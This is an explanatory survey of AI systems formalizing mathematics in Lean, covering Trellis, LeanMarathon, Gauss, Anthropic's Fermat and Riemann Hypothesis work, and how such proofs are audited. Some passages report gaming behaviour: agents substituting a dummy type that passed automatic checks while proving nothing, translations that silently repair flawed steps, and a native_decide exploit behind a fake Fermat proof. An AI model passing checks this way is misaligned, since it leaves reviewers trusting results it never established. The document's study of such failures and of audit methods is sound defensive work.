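Trellis deals with false reports by building the project in an environment that the agents can't reach, and by checking there which axioms each proof uses. To keep the theorem from changing, it settles the Lean statements before any proving starts and asks a person to approve them. A program lists what the person has to read, which is the statement of each target theorem and every definition outside Mathlib that it depends on, directly or indirectly. The program leaves out proofs because they don't affect what a theorem means. If an agent later changes anything on this list, the approval lapses.

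To prevent empty wrapping, Trellis lets an agent that can't prove a lemma do only one thing instead, which is spell out the argument in smaller lemmas. Other agents check that the paper really uses each new lemma's claim, that the lemma doesn't restate an existing one, and that its Lean version matches its prose. If the lemma doesn't have a Lean proof yet, they also check its prose proof line by line. Pegden bases this approach on what mathematicians mean by a rigorous proof, one in which anyone could routinely expand any step to any level of detail.

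Pegden's main test was a new paper by Domagoj Bradač on Ramsey numbers. The Ramsey number R(s, k) is the smallest n such that every graph on n vertices contains either s vertices that are all connected to each other or k vertices with no connections among them. The finished project has 156 entries and 12,854 lines of Lean, but a person had to approve only the five target theorems and four definitions. The prose proofs grew from about 3,700 words in the paper to 15,196. The run took roughly two days, used 35 per cent of the weekly allowance of a ChatGPT Pro subscription, and finished three days after the paper appeared. An earlier run on another Ramsey paper took two weeks. Pegden was still changing the system during that run, and a person had to direct Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, through the final repairs.

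Human approval and the isolated build safeguard the five theorems, but the match between the intermediate lemmas and Bradač's argument depends on model judges. In this run one model, GPT-5.5, played every role. The judges passed 226 of 234 submissions during the proving phase. It is hard to say whether that reflects careful agents or lenient judges without knowing how many of those submissions were faithful.

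### What LeanMarathon proved, and where it failed

Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested LeanMarathon on two 2026 papers about problems posed by Paul Erdős, and it proved all seven target theorems without a `sorry`. The table gives each project's size, the working time along its longest chain of dependent tasks, and its cost at OpenAI's list prices.

| Target | Lines of Lean | Lemmas and theorems proved | Time (hours) | Cost |
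|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrationality of certain series (four theorems) | 8,513 | 111 | 11.6 | $257 |
| Erdős problem 1196 | 3,988 | 44 | 11.5 | $189 |
| Erdős problems 164 and 1217 | 14,592 | 103 | 40.7 | $624 |

The last run built on the finished code for problem 1196, and its line count includes that code. Harmonic's Aristotle, given the same paper and targets, still had two `sorry`s in its formalization of the irrationality paper after 40 hours. For problem 1196, it produced only a 24-line file whose single theorem was unproved.

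Most of the effort went into steps that the papers pass over quickly. The proof for problem 1217 takes about 62 lines of prose and became roughly 84 entries in the blueprint, including 22 for a construction that the paper covers with the words "an induction gives". Lean gives a divergent series the sum 0, so the first Lean version of problem 1196 held even for series that diverge, and the agents had to add the hypothesis that the series converges.

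LeanMarathon failed on an OpenAI proof about distances between points in the plane, which relies on deep algebraic number theory that Mathlib mostly lacks. The rules forbid assuming a missing result as an axiom, so the agents replaced the number fields with a dummy data type and filled in placeholder values. This passed all the automatic checks but proved nothing about actual number fields. Later steps needed properties that the dummy objects didn't have, so the run stalled without reporting the theorem as proved. In a shorter argument, the substitution might have gone unnoticed. Trellis's list of definitions for a person to read would reveal a dummy type in the theorem statement, but not one that appears only in the proof.

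### What Math, Inc. claims for Gauss

Math, Inc.'s main results are the strong prime number theorem, which gives a sharp estimate of how many primes lie below a given number, and the two sphere packing theorems. The sphere packing problem is to find how densely identical balls can fill a space. Maryna Viazovska solved it in dimension 8 in 2016, and shortly afterwards she and four colleagues solved it in dimension 24. The table summarizes the three projects.

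| Project | What people supplied | Time | Lean code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prime number theorem, September 2025 | Partial outlines, and review of key lemmas and strategies | A few weeks | About 25,000 lines |
| Sphere packing in dimension 8, February 2026 | Definitions, a detailed plan and about 20,000 lines of Lean | Five days | 80,000 lines, later cut to 60,000 |
| Sphere packing in dimension 24, early 2026 | The published paper | Two weeks | About 120,000 lines |

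Math, Inc. says on its project page for the prime number theorem that Gauss wrote most of the statements and proofs. The company gives no cost for any of the three.

Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* says that Gauss "automatically proved all remaining results" in dimension 8, and that the human team had expected to need six more months. Sidharth Hariharan and Viazovska had launched the project in March 2024, and the team had already broken the proof into small tasks and formalized much of the theory by the time Gauss took over. *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI*, from Viazovska's university, EPFL, more modestly says that Gauss helped "to complete certain intermediate steps".

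The human team confirms the central claim. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*, report that Lean's kernel accepts the finished proof. One of the seven, Auguste Poiroux, works at Math, Inc., while the other six work at universities. People had also written the theorem statement and its definitions before Gauss's run, so Gauss did not choose what the theorem means:

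```lean
def SpherePackingConstant (d : ℕ) : ℝ≥0∞ :=
  ⨆ S : SpherePacking d, S.density

theorem SpherePacking.MainTheorem :
    SpherePackingConstant 8 = E8Packing.density := ...
```

The symbol `⨆` denotes the least upper bound over all packings, so the theorem states that no packing in dimension 8 is denser than the one based on the E₈ lattice. A reader also has to check the definitions of `SpherePacking`, `density` and `E8Packing`, which are a few lines each.

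There is less outside evidence for dimension 24. In Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work*, Poiroux says the company gave Gauss "the paper, nothing else". Math, Inc. adds that Gauss searched the literature by itself. The dimension-8 code already existed and covers much of the same theory, but Math, Inc. doesn't say in its account how much of it the new proof reuses. Scientific American reports that the dimension-24 code has since passed verification, but not who verified it.

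Gauss and LeanMarathon, an open system, have both formalized Erdős problem 1196. Gauss did so first, in roughly 4,000 lines, and LeanMarathon later did so in 3,988 lines at a cost of $189. Zhang, Sun and colleagues gave LeanMarathon's agents no web access, so the agents couldn't look up the existing proof. At least at this scale, formalization like Gauss's no longer seems to require a closed system.

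### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive integers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a project to formalize it in Lean since 2024. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops Claude, announced that dozens of Claude agents had formalized a proof in 11 days, using about 13 million lines of Lean. That is more than five times the size of Mathlib.

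According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem, though they sometimes commented on priorities. The agents followed a 1995 exposition by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor. They also adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and an earlier project, so they had some human-written Lean to build on.

Several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating well. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that stores every theorem statement, with a description in ordinary language, in one dependency graph. Before an agent tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true. They caught several false ones, including a lemma about an hour and a half before the run ended. The lemma stated that two maps are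 equal if their r-fold multiples are equal. This is false because, if P is a nonzero point with rP = 0, shifting a map by P gives a different map with the same r-fold multiple. One agent had approved the lemma before another objected.

Anthropic reports that the run produced about six billion output tokens. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calculates that these would cost $300,000 at the list price of a comparable model, and notes that Anthropic's own costs are lower than its list prices. The estimate leaves out the text that the agents read, which can cost more than the text they write. When Ilin and Nugent had Claude formalize Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, the usage would have cost about $13,000 at list prices, including about $10,000 for re-reading stored context. They paid for a $200 subscription instead.

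Axiom, the company behind *verify_proof*, has a still larger formalization of about 16 million lines, covering the Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebraic geometry. A formalized reference work is harder to audit than a single theorem because someone has to compare every definition and theorem with the original. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a reader only has to check one statement about whole numbers.

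### Auditing a finished project

Nobody can read 13 million lines, but an audit doesn't require it. An auditor can

- rebuild the project from source on a machine that the agents never used;
- list the axioms behind the final theorem, which also reveals any remaining `sorry`;
- compare the theorem statement with a trusted version, and read the definitions it depends on;
- run an independent checker such as nanoda on the proof;
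- inspect any code that is neither a definition nor a proof, because it could change how Lean processes the rest.

*A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows why the list of axioms matters. The company found that, for one extreme input, a Lean function for cutting strings gave an empty string under its logical definition but the whole original string when compiled. The tactic `native_decide` runs compiled code and accepts the result as an axiom, so it could prove that the string was not empty, while ordinary evaluation could prove that it was. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so this allowed a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

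The editor displayed blue check marks next to the fake proof. But `#print axioms` listed `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1` in addition to the three standard axioms, which is enough for an auditor to reject the file. The kernel worked correctly. The flaw affected stable versions up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers fixed it within five days of the report.

Anthropic's run needed its own audit because Prove2Me checks theorems one at a time. If a theorem C uses A and B, the platform checks the proof of C with `sorry` standing in for the proofs of A and B. The label "Proved" on Fermat's Last Theorem therefore meant that every theorem in the graph followed from the ones below it. To turn this into a complete proof, the agents planned to download and recompile everything, then check that each proof matched its statement on the platform and used only the standard axioms and its declared prerequisites,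 and that the graph had no circular dependencies. If these conditions hold, the theorems at the bottom of the graph depend on nothing unproved, and so neither do the theorems above them, up to the final one. Minutes after the label changed to "Proved", a Claude agent told the team that this recheck still had to be done.

Anthropic reports that the finished proof uses only the three standard axioms and passed `comparator` and nanoda, and that its statement matches the one in Mathlib. According to The Next Web, Buzzard compiled the code himself, which took nearly twenty times as long as compiling Mathlib on a 96-core machine, and ran the standard checking tool. He also had an agent list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. He read the roughly 100 lines it found, which only defined a convenient tactic, and concluded that a hidden exploit was extremely unlikely. His check is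 strong evidence because he had his own project on the same theorem and little reason to be generous.

Gauss's dimension-8 proof is slightly harder to audit because Mathlib has no reference statement for it, so the audit depends on reading the human team's definitions.

### Objections from the people who maintain the code

Mathematicians who build Lean libraries have been less enthusiastic than the companies. Hariharan and colleagues found that Gauss wrote some proofs hundreds of lines long and proved trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2. It repeated itself instead of writing reusable lemmas, and re-proved special cases of theorems that Mathlib already has. Cutting the code from 80,000 to 60,000 lines was harder than generating it.

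Ilin and Nugent examined the same problem in their formalization of Grothendieck's theorem. One of them, a Lean expert, reviewed the first complete version, and the agents then spent about two weeks working through the review. They handled specific requests well, such as proving a lemma under a weaker hypothesis, but didn't get better at choosing definitions. The reviewer considered one of the 62 definitions the agents had introduced well made. Another merely renamed "n is less than the dimension of X", which makes the code harder to read and stops Lean's simplification tactic from recognizing the expression. These complaints come from a single reviewer who is also an author and may be a harsh judge, but they agree with those about Gauss.

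The Fermat proof can't enter Mathlib as it stands either. Buzzard, a Mathlib maintainer, says the library doesn't accept reviews by AI and that people are reluctant to review generated code. More than 600 proposed changes were already active in the review queue.

The sphere packing project also caused ill feeling. Hariharan told Scientific American that Math, Inc. shared some results in the autumn of 2025 and then stopped communicating, so the team didn't know whether the company was still working on the problem. The team had intended part of the work for a student's undergraduate thesis. They mainly wanted to understand the proof better and build a library that others could use, but Gauss worked directly toward proving the theorem.

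The companies have responded to some of this criticism. Poiroux says his small team couldn't improve Gauss and work with Hariharan's group at the same time, that it hadn't thought through the consequences, and that it will be more careful. Math, Inc. says it used Gauss to shrink the whole sphere packing project from 500,000 lines to about 200,000 and is working with the maintainers to keep the code usable. Buzzard himself describes the Fermat proof as "robust enough to be built upon", because its later layers use its earlier ones. Ilin and Nugent accept that code with too many narrow lemmas could still be useful in a large collection that agents search, though not in one that people curate.

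Ugly code is a smaller problem for grading, because nobody needs to maintain a translated proof after reading the verdict. It still matters in the parts a person has to read, which are the definitions behind the theorem and, if the grade concerns the argument, the lemmas meant to represent its steps.

Missing foundations are a more serious limit on grading. Poiroux told Scientific American that Lean still lacks the building blocks for many areas, so Math, Inc. couldn't formalize proofs in them. The Fermat run shows that agents can now build a great deal themselves, but few graders could spend that much on one proof. Gaps in Mathlib also change the argument. It had little support for contour integrals, so Hariharan's team had to choose particular contours and use a non-standard proof of one standard result about modular forms. A Lean proof that replaces a step in this way doesn't test the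 step in the paper.

### Why correct papers are an incomplete test

The Gauss and Fermat projects started from proofs that specialists had accepted for years. Jeremy Avigad, a mathematician whom Hariharan and colleagues quote, writes that "the correctness of Viazovska's result was never in doubt." Buzzard puts the chance that Wiles's proof is correct at 99.9 per cent, and says that the formalization adds nothing to the mathematics. These projects therefore show that agents can translate correct proofs, which raises the share of correct proofs that pass a check. They do not estimate the share of wrong proofs that pass, and the earlier calculations with Bayes' rule show that a grader needs both shares.

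The newer papers come closer to a test, and LeanMarathon found an error in the irrationality paper. For a sequence aₙ, the proof picks an index R, finds the last index P below R at which aₙ ≥ eⁿ fails, and then uses aₙ ≥ eⁿ for every n from P + 1 to R + 1. But its choice of R guarantees the inequality only at R + 1, not at R. A Worker reported the unjustified step, the Refiner changed a lemma to allow for a failure at R, and the theorem still held.

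The final Lean file compiles without a `sorry`, just as it would if the paper had been correct, so anyone who looked only at the file would accept the flawed proof. The same would happen with the faulty proof that x² + 1 > x if the Refiner replaced its false step with the completed square. Scientific American reports that Math, Inc.'s systems can detect and correct minor errors in papers, so such errors could go unnoticed in their finished proofs in the same way.

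LeanMarathon records its repairs, while simpler translators make corrections silently. Its Refiner must classify each defect as a mistake in the blueprint or a gap in the source. In the run on problems 164 and 1217, it recorded 26 mistakes in the blueprint and 6 gaps in the source. Trellis requires a separate file for every authorized departure from the paper, with an argument for why the proof still works. A grader could read these records instead of the final verdict, though a model decides what goes into them. Most of the 6 gaps were places where the paper compresses a long argument, such as a step described as "a routine calculation", and most readers wouldn't count those as errors.

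Without such records, it can be unclear which argument an agent has formalized. On the sixth day of the Fermat run, a human reviewer's remark prompted a Claude agent to reread the finished part on a theorem by Barry Mazur. The agent concluded that the Lean proof followed Mazur's 1977 argument, not the 1978 one that it believed people usually cite. For the sphere packing proof in dimension 8, Hariharan and colleagues were still investigating how closely Gauss's code matches the intended argument.

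The first version of Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which he presented in June 1993, is an example of the kind of input a grader has to handle. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap, which Wiles needed a year to repair with the help of his former student Richard Taylor. The theorem was true all along, so an agent strong enough to find the repair could have turned the 1993 manuscript into a complete Lean proof without revealing that the original step failed, which is what the reviewers needed to know.

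## Research proofs written by models

Gauss and the Fermat agents worked on theorems that specialists already believed. In 2026 models also began to produce new theorems. Nobody knows beforehand whether these are true, and a Lean check can settle that. Whether the check also tests a written argument depends on what the model wrote, where the Lean statement came from and what people read afterwards.

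### Four questions about a Lean file

Kevin Buzzard, who recompiled Anthropic's Fermat proof, runs the blog Xena. Its post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) lists four questions to ask before believing a theorem because of AI-generated Lean code. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* summarizes them.

1. Is the Lean statement the right one?
2. Does the code compile?
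3. Does it prove exactly that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a flaw in Lean?

For the first question, Buzzard gives a plausible Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which a, b and c are natural numbers. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false:

```lean
example : ¬ ∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n := by
  intro h
  exact h 0 0 0 3 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
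```

A mathematician who knows Lean can spot this quickly because the statement is one line long. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture is much harder to check. One proposed for Google DeepMind's collection of conjectures relies on over 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks.

When a theorem is already established, a finished proof is good evidence that its Lean statement is right, since a mistake in a definition often makes the Lean statement false. Buzzard makes this point about Axiom's formalization of the classification of finite simple groups. He has not met anyone who claims to have checked all of the formalization's definitions.

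A Lean proof is weaker evidence that the statement was translated faithfully when the problem is open. Suppose that 80 per cent of Lean statements are faithful, and that a prover can prove 10 per cent of the unfaithful ones because they are trivial or vacuous. If it can also prove 90 per cent of the faithful versions of established theorems, a proved statement is faithful with probability 0.72/0.74, or 97 per cent. If it can prove only 5 per cent of the faithful versions of open problems, the probability is 0.04/0.06, or 67 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why the Lean statement needs closer checking when the proof is of a famous conjecture.

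### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Every result has a prose manuscript, but only some have Lean code.

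The share with Lean code depends on whether one counts papers or main results. Xena puts it at around 45 per cent of the papers, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites the repository's figure of about 42 per cent of the main results. Buzzard counts about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI presented the files as Lean code that goes with the papers and never claimed that they always covered the main result.

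OpenAI calls the 722 manuscripts raw research data and warns that results without a formalization may contain errors, as some did. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them in less than 24 hours. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more to repair proofs, correct claims and clarify hypotheses, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the sign error, but Infobae's later article credits outside experts.

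None of the three withdrawn papers had a Lean proof. If 55 per cent of the manuscripts, or about 400, have no Lean code, the three withdrawals are less than 1 per cent of those. The true error rate is probably higher, because nobody could read 400 research papers in one day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Alex Townsend of Cornell University said OpenAI should have released the manuscripts that had Lean proofs first.

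The manuscripts with Lean code also needed more work. On 12 November Buzzard wrote that for many of them nobody had yet gone through the four questions systematically, although he had no reason to expect failures. Several mathematicians suspect that the model chose some of the problems itself, because they are so specialised. If so, readers have to compare the Lean statement with the model's own prose instead of a question that a person had already posed.

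Even where Lean proves a manuscript's main theorem, the written argument may still contain an error that the translation repaired.

### Prose first, then Lean

Kim, Ryu and Das Gupta built a system in which the Lean check comes before people write the paper. AutoOPT, which Kim, Ryu and Das Gupta (2026), in *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research*, describe, looks for faster gradient methods. These methods minimize a function f by moving repeatedly against its slope:

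xᵢ = xᵢ₋₁ − Σⱼ hᵢⱼ f′(xⱼ),

where the sum runs over all earlier points. The step sizes hᵢⱼ define the method.

1. An optimization program searches numerically for the step sizes with the best worst-case guarantee.
2. A language model guesses a formula for those numbers and writes candidate convergence proofs.
3. An agent formalizes the theorems and proofs in Lean.
4. People interpret the verified results and write them up.

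The researcher approves or revises the output of every stage. In one of the two case studies, the system found a method for smooth convex functions whose final point satisfies

‖∇f(x_N)‖² ≤ ϖ⁴L²‖x₀ − x⋆‖² / (N + 1)⁴.

Here L bounds how fast the slope can change, x⋆ is a minimizer, and ϖ ≈ 2.622 is the lemniscate constant. The bound is about 1.35 times better than the previous best. Lean accepted the main theorems of both case studies. A reader still has to check that the Lean definition of the method has the right step sizes, since an error there would make the theorem about a different algorithm. The numerical results from the first stage help with this check, because the formula has to reproduce them.

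In *Chebyshev Quotients, Demazure Multiplicities, and Dyck-Path Models*, Biswal, Ono and Zhang (2026) report that AxiomProver, from the company Axiom, autonomously proved and formalized their theorems, given only statements in ordinary language. The theorems concern fractions built from the polynomials p₀ = p₁ = 1 and pᵣ₊₁ = pᵣ − x·pᵣ₋₁. The first main result is that the power series of such a fraction either has finitely many terms or has only positive coefficients from some point on. For example, p₂ = 1 − x, so 1/p₂ = 1 + x + x² + …, whose coefficients are all positive, while p₂/p₂ = 1 has only one term.

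The paper also includes an ordinary proof of this result, which a specialist can check without Lean. The proof uses the facts that the smallest root of the denominator controls the distant coefficients and that the numerator is positive at that root. These fractions are studied for their link to representation theory, which comes from a formula that Biswal proved earlier.

In August 2026, Anthropic used both human review and a Lean formalization to check a result about the Riemann zeta function. Claude wrote up its findings as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist validate them. Two Anthropic mathematicians examined the work, while Claude and another employee produced a Lean formalization that, according to Anthropic, passes `comparator`. The human review covers the written argument and the formalization covers the theorem, so one check might catch an error that the other missed.

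### A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis without a written argument

The Riemann Hypothesis is the conjecture, made in 1859, that all the points where the zeta function equals 0, apart from the negative even numbers, have real part 1/2. These points determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. He released about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note.

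Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the claimed proof has a machine-written prose version of more than 250,000 pages, which the mathematician, Alpöge, considers unreadable. A note sketches the idea, which builds on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Alpöge admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his account of them "might make zero sense". He said that the Lean code should settle any doubt.

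The Lean statement was already in Mathlib, so neither Alpöge nor Claude wrote it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it over a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. The statement is that if the zeta function equals 0 at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then s has real part 1/2. It excludes s = 1 because the zeta function has no value there on paper, but Mathlib has to assign one. A reader also has to trust Mathlib's definition of `riemannZeta`. There is good evidence that the definition is correct, because Loeffler and Stoll's project also proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which relies on the same theory.

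The next day, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in the proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* attributes those words to the Lean Focused Research Organisation, the non-profit that develops Lean. In fact the two communities issued the statement jointly, and the organisation endorsed it. The statement answers each of Buzzard's four questions:

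- Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's statement.
- Dozens of people compiled the library and obtained the same export file.
- Two independent tools, `comparator` and `con-leche --compare`, confirmed that the code proves Mathlib's statement.
- Several checkers accepted the exported proof.

The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family that includes the zeta function, but not for broader classes of L-functions.

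Mathematicians have yet to work through the ideas in the proof. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft exposition, and that on 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved. The institute considers a prize only after publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, so the listing doesn't imply doubt about the Lean code.

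### Why several kernels checked the same proof

Any single checker can have a bug that lets a false proof through. Breitner (2026), a Lean developer, explains in the 3 December post *Riemann con leche* why this became urgent that year. AI models had become good at finding bugs, and discoveries in Lean's kernel and other checkers briefly spiked. People also worried that an agent might find it easier to exploit a bug than to prove a hard theorem. Breitner has not seen an agent attempt this unless explicitly asked to.

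The first defence is to export the finished proof as plain data and run it through checkers that different people wrote in different languages, since a programming mistake in one is unlikely to recur in another. The export also keeps any malicious code in the Lean source away from the checkers. Sutherland (2026) used Claude Code to run the checkers on Alpöge's proof and logged the runs in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The table gives the results on the evening of 20 November.

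| Checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel, one module at a time | Accepted all 175,187 modules |
| Lean's own kernel, full export | Still running |
| nanoda, written in Rust | Accepted the full export in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| lean4lean, one module at a time | Accepted all modules, five of them only after Sutherland raised a step limit |
| con-leche, latest version | Accepted the full export in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
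| con-leche and con-ron, older versions | Declined, because they don't support one type in the proof |

Sutherland correctly treated the five timeouts and two refusals as inconclusive. Reports disagree about whether the official kernel had finished its run on the full export. The communities' statement of 21 November lists that kernel among the checkers that had checked the export, but *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports from the log's 22 November update that the run was still going. This makes little difference to the evidence, since the same kernel had already accepted every module separately.

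Independent programs don't protect against a flaw in Lean's logic, because they all implement that logic. Breitner's answer was a checker that justifies its steps in ordinary set theory. In his first attempt, begun in July, the checker proved each step as it went. For instance, when it simplified an expression e to e′, it also proved that e and e′ stand for the same set. The extra bookkeeping made the checker too slow, and he abandoned the attempt.

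His later checker, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can never accept a false statement, provided set theory is sound. Because this proof covers the whole program, con-leche needs no extra proof for each step, which is partly why it checked about 1.5 million declarations in minutes. By December, the public Lean Kernel Arena had collected 36 checkers.

All of this concerns whether the Lean statement has a valid proof. For the Riemann Hypothesis, little else needs checking, because the statement is short and was written before the proof. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of something being wrong is approximately zero.

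### A valid proof of a weaker theorem

In a press release of 26 October 2026, OpenAI claimed to have proved the existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together. It said the work included a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory exists, which is part of a Millennium Prize problem. The physicists handling the proof later released the Lean code with an assessment, but withheld a 1,147-page explanation.

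*The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post by a fierce critic of the announcement, argues that the released code proves a weaker theorem than the one announced. According to the post, the code establishes only "weak existence". Such an argument shows that a sequence of approximations has some limit, but not that the limit has the required properties. The official description of the prize problem specifically excludes such a proof unless other techniques establish those properties.

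This is one hostile reader's view, but no one could refute it from a kernel's output. To check it, someone has to read the Lean statement, the official problem and the announcement.

### When Lean comes before the prose

The cases differ mostly in what readers have besides the Lean code.

| Case | Prose argument | Source of the Lean statement | What people still have to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's manuscripts with Lean code | A manuscript for each result | OpenAI's repository | Whether Lean states the main theorem |
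| AutoOPT | Candidate proofs by a model, then a paper by people | The Lean stage, with human approval | The definition of the method and the bound |
| AxiomProver | Proofs in the published paper | AxiomProver, from the authors' prose | The definitions of the fractions and paths |
| Anthropic's August result | A paper by Claude | Claude and an employee | The Lean statement and the paper |
| Riemann Hypothesis | A four-page sketch | Mathlib | Mathlib's definition of the zeta function |
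| Yang–Mills | An explanation that the group withheld | The released code | Whether the theorem matches the announcement |

The first four have written arguments, and a passed check supports each one to the extent that the Lean proof follows the same steps. AutoOPT comes closest to the grading procedure, because a model's prose proof is checked in Lean before people rely on it. For the Riemann Hypothesis, there is no complete written argument to grade, only a formal proof.

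Rubinstein's exposition has to translate in the other direction, from Lean into prose, and in the Yang–Mills case other groups had AI agents doing the same within hours of the code's release. Such an explanation can be wrong even though the Lean proof is right. A model asked to explain the Lean theorem `claim`, which proves x² + 1 > x by completing the square, could falsely write that x² ≥ x for every real x and that the result follows. The kernel would not catch this error, because it checks only the Lean proof. Readers have to check the exposition as they would any other proof, although they can look up how Lean establishes a doubtful step.

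### Asking the author

A paper's author can often settle what a translator would otherwise guess. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system for checking written papers. Rethlas, Archon and LeanMarathon also formalize informal arguments or whole papers, but PaperFormalizer asks the author for decisions along the way.

An agent first splits the paper into a dependency graph of definitions, assumptions and results. A reviewer agent then checks each item for faithfulness to the paper, ambiguity and correctness. It can call a result wrong only if it has a counterexample that satisfies the paper's assumptions. If the intended reading is unclear, it stops and asks the author, who also decides on any repair that would substantively change a main result. After this review, agents formalize the revised statements in Lean and prove them. The final report lists every repair, added condition and chosen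 reading.

The team tried it on three of its own papers. In one, about the effects of a treatment under extreme conditions, five of the seven results did not hold as printed. The main formula estimates the effect when an unobserved noise variable is very large, using outcomes that people actually had. The reviewer's counterexample can be told in simplified form:

- Half of the people receive the treatment, at random. W is the size of the noise, and it exceeds w with probability w⁻³ for w ≥ 1.
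- A treated person's outcome is W. An untreated person's outcome is 0, but under treatment it would have been (1 − W⁻³)^(−1/3).
- That expression has the same distribution as W, so the paper's assumption that the treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes holds.
- When W is very large, however, the expression is close to 1. Only the treated half reacts strongly to extreme noise.

The formula uses only the treated half and gives 3/2, but the true effect, averaged over both halves, is 3/4. The repair adds three smaller conditions and the missing assumption that treatment is unrelated to the average potential outcomes even once the noise is known.

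All seven revised results now have Lean proofs with no `sorry` and no extra axioms, and the report lists what had to change. The report also matters for results that the paper only cites, because these often enter the Lean code as explicit hypotheses of a theorem, and `#print axioms` does not list hypotheses.

The evidence comes from the system's developers, who worked on their own papers and didn't measure how many errors the reviewer missed. An author may also approve a mistaken reading. Mathematicians are starting to do this kind of checking without a dedicated system. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) explains how he uses Lean to improve his research and links to instructions for others who subscribe to a frontier model.

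### Evidence for each part of a translation

According to *AIProver*, a translated proof should compile, be complete, keep the theorem's original meaning, and follow the written argument. Lean can certify only the first two. On ShadowBench, a set of research-level problems, the best agent's Lean compiled for 61.8 per cent of statements, but only 11.2 per cent matched the meaning of the original.

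During training, the system's verifiers return a score and a "certificate" for each property they test. If a file doesn't compile, its certificate contains Lean's error messages, with the position of each error and the goals still open. The certificates are for improving the model and the software around it, not for helping readers audit a finished theorem.

The reward depends on v, the score for the theorem's meaning, which is 0, 0.5 or 1:

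- An incomplete proof that compiles earns 0.15 + 0.35v.
- A complete proof earns 0.30 + 0.60v, or up to 1 if the theorem is fully right.

A complete proof of the wrong theorem therefore earns 0.30, less than the 0.50 for an unfinished proof of the right one. A reward based only on whether Lean accepts the proof would reverse that order. Computing v this way requires a trusted Lean version of each training problem, and new theorems don't have one.

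The tests used 771 problems that had no public Lean version, taken from a textbook and from the library of Mizar, an older proof assistant. With up to four attempts per problem, Claude Code produced a complete proof of the right theorem for 41.9 per cent of them on its own and for 79.8 per cent with AIProver as an added skill. AIProver alone reached 36.7 per cent, at about $0.32 per attempt.

The reward leaves out the fourth property, whether the Lean proof follows the written one. *AIProver* states that there is no reliable check for this, because current methods depend on model judges, which are slow and can give different answers to the same question. A system trained this way learns to keep the theorem, but it gets no reward for translating a wrong step faithfully instead of correcting it.
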